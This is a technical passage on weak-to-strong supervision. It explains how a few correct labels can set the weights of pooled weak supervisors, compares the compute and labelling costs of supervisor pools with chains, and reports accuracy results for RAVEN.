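RAVEN's successes are consistent with this result. They show that, on the datasets tested, the best supervisor was often close to the consensus, which no one could have established from the unlabelled data alone.

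### What a few correct labels settle

The developer in the example is missing one number, the coefficient of *u* in the correct answer. The developer can estimate it by multiplying each correct answer by *u* and averaging the results. Choosing the weights from this estimate adds 1/*n* to the student's error on average, where *n* is the number of correctly labelled examples. With 25 labels, the added error would be 0.04, compared with 0.25 for equal weights. If the developer knew that only these two worlds were possible, one label would be enough.

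For *m* supervisors, choosing the best weights requires at most *m* − 1 such numbers. The expected loss from estimating them is roughly proportional to (*m* − 1)/*n* and does not grow with the number of features the student uses, so a few labels can be enough to choose weights even if they are far too few to train the student directly. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can reduce the requirement further, but developers rarely know this about language models, let alone people.

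Predicting whether the student will beat its pooled supervisors is a separate problem from choosing their weights. In the example, the outcome depends on how the correct answer relates to *v*, which has no effect on the best weights. The prediction takes more labels when the student's error is closer to the pooled supervisors' error, and halving the difference requires about four times as many.

The labels also have to cover the questions on which the supervisors differ. If they differ mainly on a rare kind of question, a random sample may contain no questions of that kind.

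All of this assumes the student is linear in its labels, so that training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as mixing separately trained students. This holds for a linear probe fitted with squared error and fixed settings, but generally not for full fine-tuning or when the learning rate is retuned for every mixture. The paper's experiments use only synthetic data. In one simulated pool with structured errors, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was just 0.34, but nobody has measured this correlation for language models.

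### The cost of *m* supervisors

A pool of *m* supervisors and a chain with *m* models before the final student require the same number of training runs, but differ in which models they use and when. The table assumes *n* examples per labelling pass and, for the chain, new examples at every step.

| | Direct transfer | Pool | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models to train, including the student | 2 | *m* + 1 | *m* + 1 |
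| Labelling passes | 1 | *m* | *m* |
| Unlabelled examples | *n* | *n* | *mn* |
| Labels from the original weak supervisors | *n* | *mn* | *n* |
| Can the models before the student train at the same time? | – | Yes, except with boosting | No |

If training the student takes 100 units of compute and training a small supervisor takes 1, using a pool of five supervisors takes 105 units in total, while a chain with one supervisor and a 10-unit intermediate model takes 111. When the student is only a linear probe, training the supervisors can take more compute than training the student. In RAVEN's image experiments, training each supervisor took up to a day on one GPU, while training the student on stored activations took at most an hour.

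Boosted supervisors take longer to train because they are trained one after another. All *m* supervisors also generate each answer together, so labelling takes *m* times the computation of a single supervisor. Training the student takes the same amount of computation as before.

Using correct labels to choose the weights can take much more compute. With a linear student, a developer can train one student per supervisor and then mix them, which is equivalent to training one student on the mixed labels. With a fine-tuned language model, training five such students would take 500 units of compute instead of 100, and mixing their predictions would no longer be equivalent.

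If the weak supervisors are people, the fourth row of the table matters most. Five people labelling 50,000 examples each would produce 250,000 human labels, whereas a chain needs only the first 50,000 labels from people, and models generate the rest.

Few experiments directly compare the accuracy of chaining and pooling. On the three shifted image datasets, a chain with one intermediate model averaged 48.5%, compared with 49.8% for three equally weighted supervisors and 52.0% for RAVEN. On reviews from new reviewers, the chain and equal weights had almost the same accuracy, and RAVEN again did better. These chains used the same examples at both steps, so the intermediate model relabelled data it had just trained on; OpenAI's chess chain avoided this. Chaining did slightly better than joint supervision in the Alice experiments.
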